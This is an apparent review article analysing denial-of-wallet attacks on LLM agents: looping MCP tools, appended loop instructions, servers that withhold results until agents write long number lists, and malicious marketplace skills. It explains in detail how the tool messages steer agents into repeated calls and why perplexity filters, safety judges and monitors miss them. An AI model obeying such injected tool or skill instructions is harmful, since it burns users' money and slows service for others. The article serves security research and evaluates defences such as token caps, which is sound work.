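The cap limits the worst case but doesn't stop the attack. The strongest decoy against GPT-5 produced an average of 15,500 reasoning tokens, which would fit under the 16,384-token cap. A lower cap would save more tokens but could interrupt legitimate reasoning. Without a decoy, o1 needed an average of 1,300 tokens per murder mystery, and harder problems need far more. If a model reaches the cap before it finishes reasoning, it may return an incomplete answer or none, and as Kumar and colleagues point out, the user may still pay for it.

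The cap applies to each response separately, so it doesn't limit the total across repeated calls like those in the weather loop. An agent that writes 400 tokens before each of 100 calls writes 40,000 in all, more than twice the cap, though each response uses less than 3% of it. Making each response more concise doesn't reliably end such a loop either, as Lee and colleagues found with NoWait, which suppresses words associated with prolonged reasoning. To limit the total, the host has to limit both n and M.

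## Fourteen looping tools added to a working set

In February 2026, Lee and colleagues tested how much extra work looping tools could cause through repeated calls. They added 14 such tools to sets of ordinary ones and counted the tokens that agents used with and without the looping tools. Other researchers had already used a cruder method to make agents repeat themselves.

### An order to repeat

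In *Breaking Agents* (2025, first posted in July 2024), Zhang, Tan and colleagues looked for ways to make agents fail without asking them to do anything obviously harmful. Their loop attack added an instruction to the end of the user's request, telling the agent to drop the task and keep repeating its last action. They tested it on 144 simulated jobs, with a second language model standing in for the tools. The instruction raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents running GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2.

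Swapping letters, paraphrasing the request or appending machine-generated gibberish mostly had little effect, so the agents seem to have failed because they followed the instruction. When Zhang and colleagues asked the agents' own models whether various injected instructions violated policy, the models flagged every attempt at data theft but none of the loop instructions.

Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for email and one for analysing data files. In some tests they put the instruction in material the agents would read while working, which is closer to what a tool's publisher can do, but this was much less effective. The email agent failed in 90% of cases when the loop instruction came with the user's request, but in only 20% when it came in an incoming email. For the data agent, the figures were 85% and zero. An instruction to take one specific wrong action was more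 effective than the loop instruction when sent by email, succeeding in 60% of cases. They saw a similar gap in messages passed between agents, and suggest that an agent may ignore a vague order to repeat itself but act on a concrete one that fits its job.

Each message returned by Lee and colleagues' tools contains an instruction to make a particular next call, and most of those calls sound like part of doing the job carefully.

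### Three families of tools

Lee and colleagues spread their 14 tools over three MCP servers. The tools' code is trivial, and the researchers needed no automated search to refine the wording, unlike Zhou and colleagues, whose attack optimises what the server returns.

Three of the tools prompt the agent to write out a marker or confirm some text a number of times, and the reply then prompts it to make another call with a higher count. These tools make each response longer and add more responses, so they cause both token-level and structural overthinking.

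Five tools force refinement. Together they form a five-stage review process (analysis, validation, refinement, verification and finalisation), and the last stage leads back to the first.

The remaining six tools distract the agent by widening the task. They prompt it to estimate running time, list edge cases, consider alternative approaches, give historical background, describe practical applications and check assumptions, even when the user's question doesn't call for it. The assumption check restarts the series.

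What the families have in common is the cycle described earlier. With t_1 to t_k standing for the tools called in turn, it runs

t_1 → t_2 → … → t_k → t_1

Lee and colleagues distinguish three forms of loop. In a self-loop, k = 1, as with the repetition tools and the earlier weather example. A multi-step cycle passes through several tools before returning to an earlier stage. A scope-expanding loop also passes through several tools, but each tool adds a new subtask, and the last tool leads back to the start.

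The definition also covers some benign behaviour. The retried flight booking mentioned earlier is a cycle, but it repeats only once and the repeat is useful. The attack tools are wasteful because they keep the agent repeating the cycle without learning anything from it.

### One refinement cycle, call by call

Suppose a user asks an agent for a short function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the agent's tools include the five refinement tools.

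1. The agent finds a tool for analysing problems, whose description presents analysis as a required first step. It calls the tool with the problem and its intended approach. The return message summarises the analysis and asks for validation next.
2. Checking a plan before writing code is sensible, so the agent calls the validation tool with its analysis and a checklist. The reply asks for refinement, or for a return to analysis if the agent has listed a problem.
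3. By now the agent has a draft, and it can nearly always find something to improve, such as what happens when two numbers are equal. It reports the change, and the reply asks for verification.
4. The agent works through a few example lists and submits the results. If it mentions a remaining concern, the reply sends it back to an earlier stage. Otherwise it goes on to finalisation.
5. The agent submits the finished function with its own ratings of completeness and confidence. Normally it would stop here. The reply asks for several full cycles, however, and directs it to analysis.
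6. The agent calls the analysis tool again, this time about a function it has already written.

A careful programmer might take any of the first five steps, and each call is a reasonable response to the message before it. The waste is visible only in the whole sequence of calls. Even if the agent follows the final message literally and runs three to five cycles, it makes 15 to 25 calls for a function of a few lines.

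The tools never run the function. The agent writes the analysis, the checklist and the test results itself and passes them as arguments, which are billed at the higher output price. The tools return only a summary and an instruction. An ordinary test could reveal a bug, but here the agent gains no new outside evidence between step 1 and step 6. An agent that honestly admits a remaining doubt is sent through the loop again, which adds to the cost.

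### A general-purpose agent with 114 tools

To measure the damage, Lee and colleagues compared a normal registry with a mixed one, using "registry" for the set of tools loaded for an agent. The mixed registry is the normal one plus the attack tools,

R_mixed = R_normal ∪ R_attack,

and the amplification factor for a question q is

Tokens(q | R_mixed) / Tokens(q | R_normal).

The token count covers everything the model reads and writes. The question and the model stay the same, so any difference comes from the added tools.

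The first experiment used a ReAct agent. For each question, the researchers drew 100 tools at random from ToolRet, a large tool collection, with an even mix of web services, code functions and custom applications. The mixed registry contained those 100 tools and the 14 attack tools. The questions came from three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; AIME 2025, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition; and HumanEval, 164 short programming tasks checked by running the code.

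The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with the normal registry and then with the mixed one. The amplification factor is in brackets.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73 → 65 (2.7×) | 70 → 37 (1.0×) | 20 → 18 (2.8×) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 57 → 53 (10.8×) | 80 → 70 (5.6×) | 77 → 57 (8.6×) |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 70 → 65 (4.7×) | 63 → 27 (3.8×) | 61 → 52 (2.7×) |
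| Qwen3-Coder | 47 → 48 (2.5×) | 20 → 23 (3.1×) | 30 → 3 (7.0×) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70 → 27 (4.0×) | 60 → 23 (9.0×) | 32 → 7 (4.6×) |
| GLM-4.7 | 59 → 54 (10.8×) | 40 → 60 (2.7×) | 41 → 9 (14.6×) |

Token use rose in all 18 pairings of model and benchmark, reaching 14.59 times the normal amount for GLM-4.7 on HumanEval. On GPQA Diamond, five of the six models stayed within eight points of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. An operator who monitored only answer quality would have missed the attack on those five. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell to 27% accuracy, about what guessing among four options would give.

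Results were worse on HumanEval and AIME. Three models dropped below 10% on HumanEval, and three lost more than 30 points on AIME. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how much checking each task needs. A science question may take one check, while code has to pass several tests and a proof-like calculation has many intermediate steps, so the agent has more chances to enter a loop. It may then run out of budget before it finishes, or spoil a correct solution by "refining" it. The study does not measure how often either happened.

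The explanation fits some rows of the table better than others. GLM-4.7's accuracy fell sharply on HumanEval but rose on AIME, while Qwen3-Thinking lost 37 points on AIME and only nine on HumanEval. Kimi-K2-Thinking lost nearly half its AIME accuracy with almost no extra tokens, so a token limit would not have caught the problem. In its case, the tools must have displaced useful reasoning instead of adding to it.

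Some of the variation may be chance. Lee and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but every accuracy figure corresponds to a whole number of correct answers in one run, such as 11 out of 30. Averages over five runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so these look like results from single runs. If so, GLM-4.7's improvement on AIME from 12 problems to 18 could easily be luck, but its fall on HumanEval from 67 tasks to 15 is too large to be.

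Several scores were also low before the attack. With the normal registry, Kimi-K2-Thinking solved 20% of HumanEval and Qwen3-Coder, a model made for programming, solved 30%, while MiniMax-M2 solved 77%. On AIME 2025, GLM-4.7 solved 40%. By comparison, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports 67% for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, working without tools. Something in the normal set-up was already lowering these agents' scores, perhaps the hundred random tools or the required answer format. A fall from 30% to 3% is still large, but it may not predict how the attack would affect an agent that normally works well.

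The random tools probably also made the attack easier. Few of them can have been relevant to a given maths problem, while tools for analysing, checking and verifying seem to suit any hard question. Blankenstein and colleagues found that how well a tool suits the question was the best predictor of which tool a model picks. The attack study did not test adding 14 harmless checking tools to the same hundred, which would have shown how much of the extra work came from the loops and how much from having relevant tools at all.

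### A coding agent with 58 tools

The second experiment partly addresses that problem by using tools that suit the job. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen Code, an open-source command-line coding agent, with 44 ordinary tools: 13 of its own; 29 from Serena, a popular server for searching and editing code; and two from Context7, which supplies documentation. Adding the 14 looping tools produced a mixed registry of 58.

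The researchers sampled ten problems from CodeElo, a competitive programming benchmark, and kept the seven that every model could solve with unmodified Qwen Code. The next table gives average token use and the factors for individual problems.

| Model | Normal | Mixed | Ratio of averages | Median problem | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9× | 13× | 5–24× |
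| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4× | 230× | 12–610× |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4× | 46× | 3–287× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5× | 6× | 3–80× |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3× | 12× | 7–971× |

The headline figure of 142.4 depends on how one averages. It is MiniMax-M2's total token use with the mixed registry divided by its total with the normal one:

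Σ m_i / Σ n_i = 142.4

where m_i and n_i are the tokens for problem i with the mixed and normal registries. The definition that Lee and colleagues give earlier in the paper is an average of the seven separate ratios, and this comes out at more than twice as much:

(1/7) Σ (m_i / n_i) ≈ 303

With only seven problems, one or two can dominate either figure. For GLM-4.6, three problems account for 94% of the tokens used with the mixed registry, and one problem alone used 123 million. Its typical problem used about 12 times the normal amount, far less than 101 times.

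The factors also depend heavily on the baseline, as they did for *OverThink* on easy factual questions. With the mixed registry, DeepSeek-V3.2 used between 1.1 and 2.6 million tokens on every problem. Its factor reached 80 on one problem mainly because that problem normally took 14,000 tokens. Keeping only problems that every model could solve removed failures unrelated to the attack, but it probably favoured easy problems with small baselines.

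MiniMax-M2's results also show a ceiling. On five of the seven problems, it used between 8.10 and 8.13 million tokens on average, and its average running time was within 12 seconds of 50 minutes. These averages are too similar to be a coincidence. Lee and colleagues report that several runs never finished on their own and were cut off without an answer, so the 142.4 figure partly reflects the cut-off.

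The experiment allowed up to 1,000 turns per session, with a tool-call depth of up to 20 in each turn. The set-ups compared in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) stop after 40 rounds, 40 turns or, by default in the LangGraph framework, 25 steps. Any of these limits would have ended the longest loops far sooner. The coding agent's own default settings give users even less protection than the experiment had, because Qwen Code does not limit the number of turns by default. Its loop detection is also meant to be off by default, according to a June 2026 code change by the contributor wenshao (2026).

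A run that uses 142 times the tokens may cost less than 142 times as much, because most of the tokens in a long loop are history that the model reads again, and providers may discount those. Lee and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, but if MiniMax-M2's 6.5 million tokens were all input at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices quoted earlier, they would cost about $52 without caching and $1.30 if every token came from the cache. Running time also grew less than token use for GLM-4.6, which used 101 times as many tokens but took only 10 times as long. The delay was still serious for MiniMax-M2, which took 50 minutes on one problem that normally took 17 seconds.

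Lee and colleagues conclude that production agents are more vulnerable than research prototypes because they have more tools through which a loop can form. The comparison doesn't establish this, since the tasks and GLM versions differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 also had a lower factor in Qwen Code (5.5) than on AIME with the ReAct agent (9.0).

All the models had openly available weights. Lee and colleagues avoided commercial services such as Claude and GPT because deliberately causing loops there might break the providers' terms. Commercial models can also loop. Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*, ran an existing loop attack called LoopTrap on Claude Sonnet 5, and it raised tool calls 2.5- to 4-fold within a limit of 40 turns. They did not test Lee and colleagues' 14 tools, so it is unknown how current commercial models would respond to them.

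### Why ordinary tools can make a loop dearer

Lee and colleagues ran the ReAct agent again with only the 14 attack tools to check whether the hundred ordinary tools in the mixed registry diluted their effect. In most pairings of model and benchmark, the agent used about as many tokens with the mixed registry as with the attack tools alone, or more. The differences were largest for GLM-4.7. On GPQA Diamond, it used 6.1 times as many tokens as the normal baseline with the attack tools alone and 10.8 times as many with the mixed registry. On HumanEval, the factors were 7.6 and 14.6.

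They suggest that calls to ordinary tools fall between repetitions of a cycle, which makes the pattern less regular and adds unrelated material to the model's context. The model then takes longer to detect that it is looping. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it.

A simpler cause would have much the same effect. A basic host, as noted earlier, resends every tool's definition with each model call, and *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) writes the total as

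K · Σ τ_i,

where K is the number of turns and τ_i is the length in tokens of the definition of tool i. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports measurements that agree, with prompts growing roughly in line with the number of tools enabled. A loop raises K, and a hundred extra tools raise the sum, so each lap costs more even if the agent's behaviour is exactly the same.

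The effect could be large enough to explain the whole difference. On HumanEval, GLM-4.7 used about 280,000 more tokens per task with the mixed registry than with the attack tools alone. If the hundred ordinary definitions took up 10,000 tokens, 28 model calls would account for that. The 10,000 is a guess, but the true figure can't be much higher, because DeepSeek-V3.2 used only about 14,000 tokens per GPQA question in its normal runs, definitions included. The paper's result tables list tokens but not calls, so they can't separate the two explanations. The number of calls would separate them, since only longer loops would increase it.

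Under either explanation, a large working set doesn't protect the agent, and it may make each pass through the loop use more resources. Some hosts would not load 114 tools at once. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* notes that the coding tools Cursor and Cline allow 40 at a time, to keep definitions from filling the context.

### Banning the word "wait"

If agents loop because they keep doubting their own work, suppressing the doubt might help. Wang and colleagues' NoWait method does this by suppressing individual words. They ran a reasoning model 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected the words that most often marked a change of direction or a recheck, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and "verify". A language model scores every possible next token at each step, and NoWait sets the scores for these words and their variants so low that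 the model almost never writes them.

Without tools, this shortened reasoning by up to 27% to 51% across five families of models. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the reduction was 13% to 31%, and accuracy changed by a few points in either direction. The models could still reconsider their work, but did so less often.

NoWait helped very little with the looping tools. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole ReAct experiment with NoWait switched on, and all 18 factors stayed above one. The highest was 15.37, for DeepSeek-V3.2 on AIME, which exceeded every factor measured without NoWait. In total across all models and benchmarks, the mixed registry used 4.5 times as many tokens as the normal one, compared with 4.9 times without NoWait.

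This is unsurprising, since NoWait shortens responses but doesn't limit how many there are. Even if every response became a third shorter, an agent that made ten times as many calls would still write nearly seven times as much. The agent also makes its next call in response to a verification request in the return message, rather than because of its own doubts, so it can comply without writing "wait". The extra token use persisted even though the ban may have made some calls harder to write, since five of the 14 tool names contain a banned word such as "verify" or "check".

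With the mixed registry, NoWait reduced token use in 13 of the 18 pairings, and by 16% overall. Part of that reduction came from Kimi-K2-Thinking, which used two-thirds fewer tokens on GPQA Diamond. But its accuracy with the normal registry fell from 73% to 31%, so NoWait was damaging its reasoning even without an attack. Qwen3-Thinking, by contrast, solved 77% of AIME under attack with NoWait and only 27% without it. Lee and colleagues don't discuss that recovery. It's a single benchmark of 30 problems, but it suggests that NoWait may sometimes protect accuracy while doing little to reduce token use.

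### Instructions in plain sight

Lee and colleagues say that no single step of the attack looks abnormal. This is true of the calls, since a monitor that checked only a tool's name, its arguments and the length of the reply would have no reason to flag one request to validate an analysis.

According to the researchers' summary, nearly every message the tools return includes a mandatory next step, and several tool descriptions require a call before the agent may answer anything. Anyone who read these messages would see that they contain orders, so the experiments show that models obey such text, not that the text is hard to spot.

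However, orders alone don't identify a hostile tool, because some tools in the coding experiment's normal registry also gave orders. Glama's *think about task adherence*, a page in a public directory of tools, describes a Serena tool that the agent is told to always call before inserting, replacing or deleting code. Glama's *think about whether you are done* describes another, which the agent is told to call whenever it feels that it has finished. Taken literally, the second instruction would keep the agent calling the tool forever, since an agent that has just confirmed it is done will presumably feel done again. Yet with these tools loaded and no attack, no model averaged more than 560,000 tokens on any problem.

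A filter that rejected every tool with commanding language would also reject Serena's. Serena ties its checks to events in the user's task, such as a code edit, so the number of checks depends on how much work there is to do. The refinement tools tie each call to the previous one, so the calls can continue after the work is complete. A reviewer has to read the tools together and follow the chain of calls to see this, because the message that restarts the cycle may be five calls away from the tool that began it.

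## Tools that withhold the answer until useless work is done

An agent in the refinement cycle could have stopped at any time because it had already written its function. An agent has less choice when a tool withholds information it needs. For example, a weather service might release the forecast only after the agent has sent several rounds of long, pointless input. Until then the agent has no answer to give, so it is right to treat the task as unfinished.

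Zhou and colleagues tested this scheme in a simulator, in work first posted in January 2026, and the models wrote 65 to 658 times as much as normal. Two months later, *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) tested it in a working personal assistant. The increases were much smaller, partly because the two groups measured different things.

### One weather request, stretched over many calls

In the earlier example, `get_weather` needed one argument, the location. A server running this scheme requires two more, the round number and a long list of whole numbers unrelated to the weather.

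1. The agent asks about New York and abbreviates the list, as a person probably would.
2. The server rejects the abbreviated list and asks for the whole of it. The round number stays the same.
3. The agent writes the list out in full. The server accepts it and asks for the next round.
4. This continues until the last round, when the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy, just as an honest server would have done after the first call.

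This is a self-loop that causes both token-level and structural overthinking. Unlike the weather loop described earlier, it ends, but the server controls when. The rising round number looks like progress, and a monitor that searches for identical calls would not flag the accepted calls, because each differs slightly from the one before.

The attacker controls only the tool server and cannot change the user's question, the model or the agent's own instructions. The attack begins only once the agent picks the tool for an ordinary reason. The experiment therefore measures the L in p × L, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the few requests for which the agent never called the tool even when it was benign.

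The researchers describe their changes as text-only because the computation that produces the result stays the same. But the server also has to check each list, count the rounds and hold back the result. An honest weather server has no reason to do this, so someone reading the malicious server's source code might notice the extra logic. Users of a remote server usually can't read its code.

### The attacker's objective

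Zhou and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

max over θ of E[C(τ(q; θ))], subject to Pr[Succ(u, τ, o) = 1] ≥ p_min.

Here θ is the server's text, q is the user's question, and τ is the series of calls and replies that follows. C counts the output tokens the model writes during this series. Succ equals 1 if the final answer o achieves the user's goal u, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. Without this minimum, the server that makes the model write the most tokens might be one that never releases its result, and users would soon remove it.

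To find effective wording, the researchers had a language model make small edits to the server's text. They chose which edits to pursue using Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the versions that have worked best so far but still explores those tried less often. Dong and colleagues wrote their version by hand.

The cap on response length applies to each list separately, because the agent writes each list as an argument of a tool call, and a tool call ends the response. With the cap at 16,384 tokens, Llama 3.3 averaged 81,830 output tokens per request on one benchmark, almost exactly five times the cap.

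The cap does restrict how much the server can request in one round. When Zhou and colleagues lengthened the list, the attack generally succeeded less often. Some models refused, citing the length of the required response. Others wrote a few introductory words, ran past the cap and sent an incomplete list, which the server rejected. Only Llama 3.3 mostly kept complying even when the list nearly reached the cap.

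### Six models in a simulator

The tests used a modified version of Qwen-Agent, an open-source agent framework, with six models: Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek-trained Llama 70B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large, Seed 32B and GLM-4.5-Air. The tasks came from two collections of tool-use problems, ToolBench (261 requests to 105 servers) and BFCL (203 requests to 80 servers), and each request needed only one tool.

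Mistral Large had the largest increase, with its average output on BFCL rising from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658-fold. Llama 3.3's rose from 260 to 81,830 on ToolBench, or 315-fold. The smallest increase was 65.5-fold, for Seed 32B on ToolBench.

The answers mostly stayed correct, so a user who judged the agent only by its answers would have noticed little wrong. With honest servers, Llama 3.3 completed 98.1% of the ToolBench requests. With malicious servers, it went through the long rounds and still reached the right answer in 96.2% of them. On BFCL, the figure under attack was 93.9%.

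Zhou and colleagues also compared their attack with OverThink, which uses a decoy problem to lengthen a single response. On ToolBench, Llama 3.3 wrote only 389 tokens with OverThink and about 210 times as many with the malicious servers. That comparison is a little unfair to OverThink, which exploits reasoning, because Llama 3.3 is not a reasoning model. Seed 32B, a better test, wrote 5,753 tokens on BFCL with OverThink and 90,298 with the malicious servers, still nearly sixteen times as many.

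### A baseline of 87 tokens

The factor of 658 has been reported more widely than the baseline it multiplies. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026), for example, reports that the attack raises the cost of a query by up to 658 times but doesn't mention that the query normally produced 87 tokens, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The paper's abstract does much the same.

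Llama 3.3 wrote 43% more tokens than Mistral Large under attack, but its output grew by less than half the factor because it normally wrote 260 tokens, compared with 87 for Mistral Large. If Mistral Large had also normally written 260 tokens, its 57,255 tokens under attack would have given a factor of 220. At the Claude Fable 5.2 output price used earlier, the attack would raise the cost of Mistral Large's output from about a third of a cent to $2.29 and the cost of Llama 3.3's from one cent to $3.27, a larger increase despite the smaller factor.

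The factor also leaves out input, which makes up most of the cost of a short request. Suppose, as in the first weather example, that the model starts with 2,000 tokens of definitions and conversation. A normal one-tool request with 87 output tokens would then cost 3.7 cents, nearly all of it for input. Under attack, with four equal rounds and no caching, the model would read about 154,000 tokens, because it rereads its own earlier lists at each call. The total would be about $3.52, or 96 times the normal bill, which is still a serious increase but far less than 658 times.

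### Energy, memory and other users

Energy use rose by roughly 100 to 560 times. For Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, it went from 5.6 watt-hours to 3,159. The graphics processors' average power typically rose only 1.4 to 2.2 times across the models, so most of the increase came from running longer. Output tokens are only a rough guide to energy use, because energy grew faster than output for Llama 3.3 (561 times against 315) and more slowly for Mistral Large on BFCL (535 against 658).

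Long runs also take up server memory that other users need. The server stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Peak use of the available cache rose from less than 1% without the attack to between 35% and 74% with it, and was highest for Mistral Large on ToolBench.

To measure the effect on other users, Zhou and colleagues ran a fixed set of ordinary requests alongside the attacked tasks on the same machine. Throughput for the ordinary requests, in tokens per second, fell by about half, so people who had never installed the malicious tool would have waited longer for their answers. The machine had eight H200 processors and handled 25 queries at once, so these figures describe many attacked tasks running together. A single agent using one malicious weather tool would not noticeably slow a large provider's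 service.

### Why the defences missed it

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, those that look for suspicious text and those that limit how much the agent can do. The first kind includes a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a passage is according to a language model. This makes it good at catching the gibberish that some automated attacks produce, but the malicious servers' messages are ordinary English and don't stand out.

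In self-monitoring, the model watches for problems in its own work, while safety judges are separate models that check the work from outside. These checks also seldom flagged the attack. The agent is using a suitable tool, the tool's answer is correct, and a list of whole numbers is not dangerous. A judge instructed to look for waste might do better, but it would have to work out that the list serves no purpose, and real services sometimes ask for strange-looking input too, such as a long access token.

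Token caps and call limits reduced the cost but didn't stop the attack, because the agent still did the useless work up to the limit. If a host allows three tool calls and caps each at 16,384 tokens, the agent can write at most 49,152 tokens making those calls, which would cost $1.97. A server that requires five rounds will then never release the forecast, so the user pays for three rounds and gets nothing. If the host allows five or more calls, the user gets the forecast but pays for all five rounds.

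The simulator limits how far these results apply to real agents. Every task needed one tool, the agent could not act outside the simulation, and it had no other tool to get around the server's demands. An assistant on someone's own computer often has a shell, a web browser and several ways to find the same fact.

### The same scheme as a skill

Dong and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and extend with skills, many of them from the ClawHub marketplace. The researchers connected it to commercial models with real billing and replaced its ordinary query skill with a malicious one. The user asked only for the latest BBC headline.

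A skill can carry out this scheme without an MCP server. According to *SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026), Anthropic's agents first read only a short description of each installed skill, then load a skill's whole instruction file when they select it. In Clawdrain, the instruction file requires the agent to produce the rounds of numbers, and an accompanying script checks them and withholds the headline. The agent has even more reason to comply with this file than with a tool's return message, because skills are meant to provide instructions for agents to follow.

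Dong and colleagues list four ways for such a skill to reach a user. An attacker can publish it on ClawHub, which at the time offered more than 5,700 skills. They can also compromise outside code or data that a legitimate skill depends on, or put the files directly on a machine they can access. Finally, some agents can write new skills, so text on a web page might lead one to create and install a harmful skill.

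### Complying, scripting and failing

The current version of the paper covers three models. Their median cumulative input, which is everything a model reads over all its calls, was 2.74 to 16.40 times the amount for the honest skill. One model complied with the demand and wrote out the lists, another wrote a script to do it, and the third went through a long process of trial and error that used many tokens.

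The first version, from March 2026, tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, with increasing demands, and the model behaved in all three of these ways. The table shows token counts, apparently from one run at each level. "Context" is the total number of tokens the session had accumulated by the end.

| Skill | Input | Output | Context | Headline delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3,600 | 425 | 28,000 | Yes |
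| 50 numbers, 2 rounds | 25,000 | 14,000 | 125,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 numbers, 3 rounds | 25,000 | 14,000 | 190,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 numbers, 5 rounds | 34,000 | 28,000 | 249,000 | No |

With the shortest list, Gemini followed the skill's instructions. Its output never expressed doubt about the procedure, which the skill's text presented as a form of verification. In one run, it described the system as "fascinatingly complex" and then continued.

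With 1,000 numbers, Gemini tried to write the list itself and made mistakes at the 372nd and 570th positions, so the script rejected the list. On its third attempt, without being told to, it wrote one line of Python to generate the numbers, saved them to a file and used that file in every later round. The researchers estimate that this cut the output needed for each round from about 1,000 tokens to about 30.

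Gemini presumably wrote the script to satisfy the skill more reliably, not to save money, but the script removed most of the work that the attack was meant to create. Only an agent that can run code can do this, and a publisher could switch to a demand that is harder to automate. The agent also has to fail a few times before it writes a script, and those failed attempts are still billed.

With 2,000 numbers and five rounds, Gemini treated the verification system as faulty after repeated rejections. It then tried the ordinary query skill, searched the web for other sources, killed stuck processes and returned to the original service, but never delivered a headline. The run lasted more than 11 minutes and accumulated 249,000 tokens of context, while the successful run with 1,000 numbers took under two minutes and 190,000 tokens.

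Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent reaches the correct answer, which makes sense for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. But attacks that fail by this measure can still be expensive for the victim. An agent that recognises a broken tool may use more tokens looking for a way around it than it would have used following the tool's instructions. Refusing those instructions saves money only if the agent then stops or quickly finds another source.

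The first version's figures are rough. It reports amplification factors of about six, seven and nine, but its context column gives 4.5 for the shortest list. Oddly, it also gives the same input and output figures for 50 numbers as for 1,000. The newer medians deserve more weight, although the account of what Gemini did doesn't depend on exact counts.

### Why the deployed factors are smaller

Dong and colleagues originally gave two reasons why their factors differed from those of Zhou and colleagues. They had asked for much shorter lists, and Gemini had found a way to avoid writing them out itself. An agent could not do this in the simulator, where the only tool it could call was the malicious one.

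The choice of measure probably matters as much. Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens, while the main Clawdrain figures are for context or cumulative input. Gemini's two successful runs used about 33 times the normal number of output tokens. The failed run used about 66 times the normal number, which matches the smallest increase in the simulator.

The baselines also differ. A working assistant reads text including its standing instructions and all its tool definitions before it does anything, and the honest headline request took up 28,000 tokens of context. Adding Mistral Large's 57,000 extra tokens to that would only triple it, but adding them to a baseline of 87 tokens gives a factor of 658.

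The attack may still be harmful in practice, but a factor measured in a bare simulator seems to be little help in estimating someone's actual bill. A cost in dollars or a count of extra tokens would probably be easier to compare.

### What the user could see

Zhou and colleagues consider an attack stealthy if the final answer is still correct. Dong and colleagues argue that in a deployed assistant, what appears on screen while the agent works matters more, and in OpenClaw that depends on the interface.

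In a chat app such as Telegram or Discord, the user sees every tool call with its arguments. Most people would be suspicious if a question about the news produced hundreds of consecutive numbers. OpenClaw's terminal interface shows only the agent's short progress comments, so the same run looks like an ordinary multi-step job. When the agent runs on a schedule, it may show nothing.

Scheduled runs can be expensive even without an attacker. Dong and colleagues mention reports from OpenClaw users that badly configured automations consumed 5.7 million tokens overnight. If all of those were input tokens, they would cost about $46 at Claude Fable 5.2 prices without caching, or a little over $1 if all were read from the cache. A malicious skill on an hourly schedule could add a smaller cost 24 times a day, and the owner might not notice until the bill arrives.

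A failed attack can be easier to notice. Gemini reported that the verification system was faulty, which might have led a careful user to inspect the skill. Other users might have concluded that the news service was down.

### Other malicious skills

Clawdrain tested one skill on one request. Zheng and Chen had a language model rewrite 50 real skills to create more work, and tested each with one task. The rewritten skills add extra reports, repeated quality checks and retries to an otherwise normal procedure, but they don't withhold the result. In one example, the user wants the agent to sort the entries in a meditation log under four Sanskrit principles. With the original skill, the agent ran three commands and edited no files. With the malicious one, it ran 28 commands and made ten edits, many of them in response to artificial error messages. The cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

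The next table shows results for four pairings of agent and model. The factors are multiples of the total tokens used with the original skill. The last three columns show the percentage of tasks completed, the last of them under a spending cap discussed below.

| Agent and model | Average factor | Median | Highest | Original skill | Malicious skill | Malicious, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
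| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3 | 4.9 | 71.6 | 76% | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 21.5 | 90% | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1 | 6.1 | 75.9 | 86% | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 26.4 | 94% | 88% | 64% |

For every task, Zheng and Chen tried about twenty versions of the malicious skill and reported the most expensive run. Agents vary from run to run, so the highest of twenty partly reflects luck. A further test suggests that luck was not the main cause. They ran ten of the finished skills, unchanged, on three new inputs each, and the skills kept 92% of their original factor on average.

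The average factors overstate the effect on the total bill because cheap tasks, such as the meditation task, tend to have the largest factors. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the average factor was 6.0, but the total cost of all 50 tasks rose by a factor of about 3.5, from $133 to $464.

In a related design, *Convergent Detour Hijacking* (2026), a skill sends the agent through other, harmless skills before it returns to the user's task. Most of the extra work in the log would then come from legitimate skills.

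Criminals already use skills to deliver attacks, though the documented cases involve theft and fraud instead of wasted tokens. According to Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks. ClawHub then introduced automated screening, but between February and May 2026 Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three delivered software that steals data from Macs. The other two used the agent to make money for their publishers, one by steering users to affiliate links and one by pooling cryptocurrency for a token scheme. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

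### What a spending cap costs

A cap on a single response does not stop the withheld-answer scheme, but Zheng and Chen capped the agent's total output over a whole task. They set the limit at twice what the agent normally wrote with the original skill. Total token use then fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times normal, so the cap eliminated most of the extra tokens.

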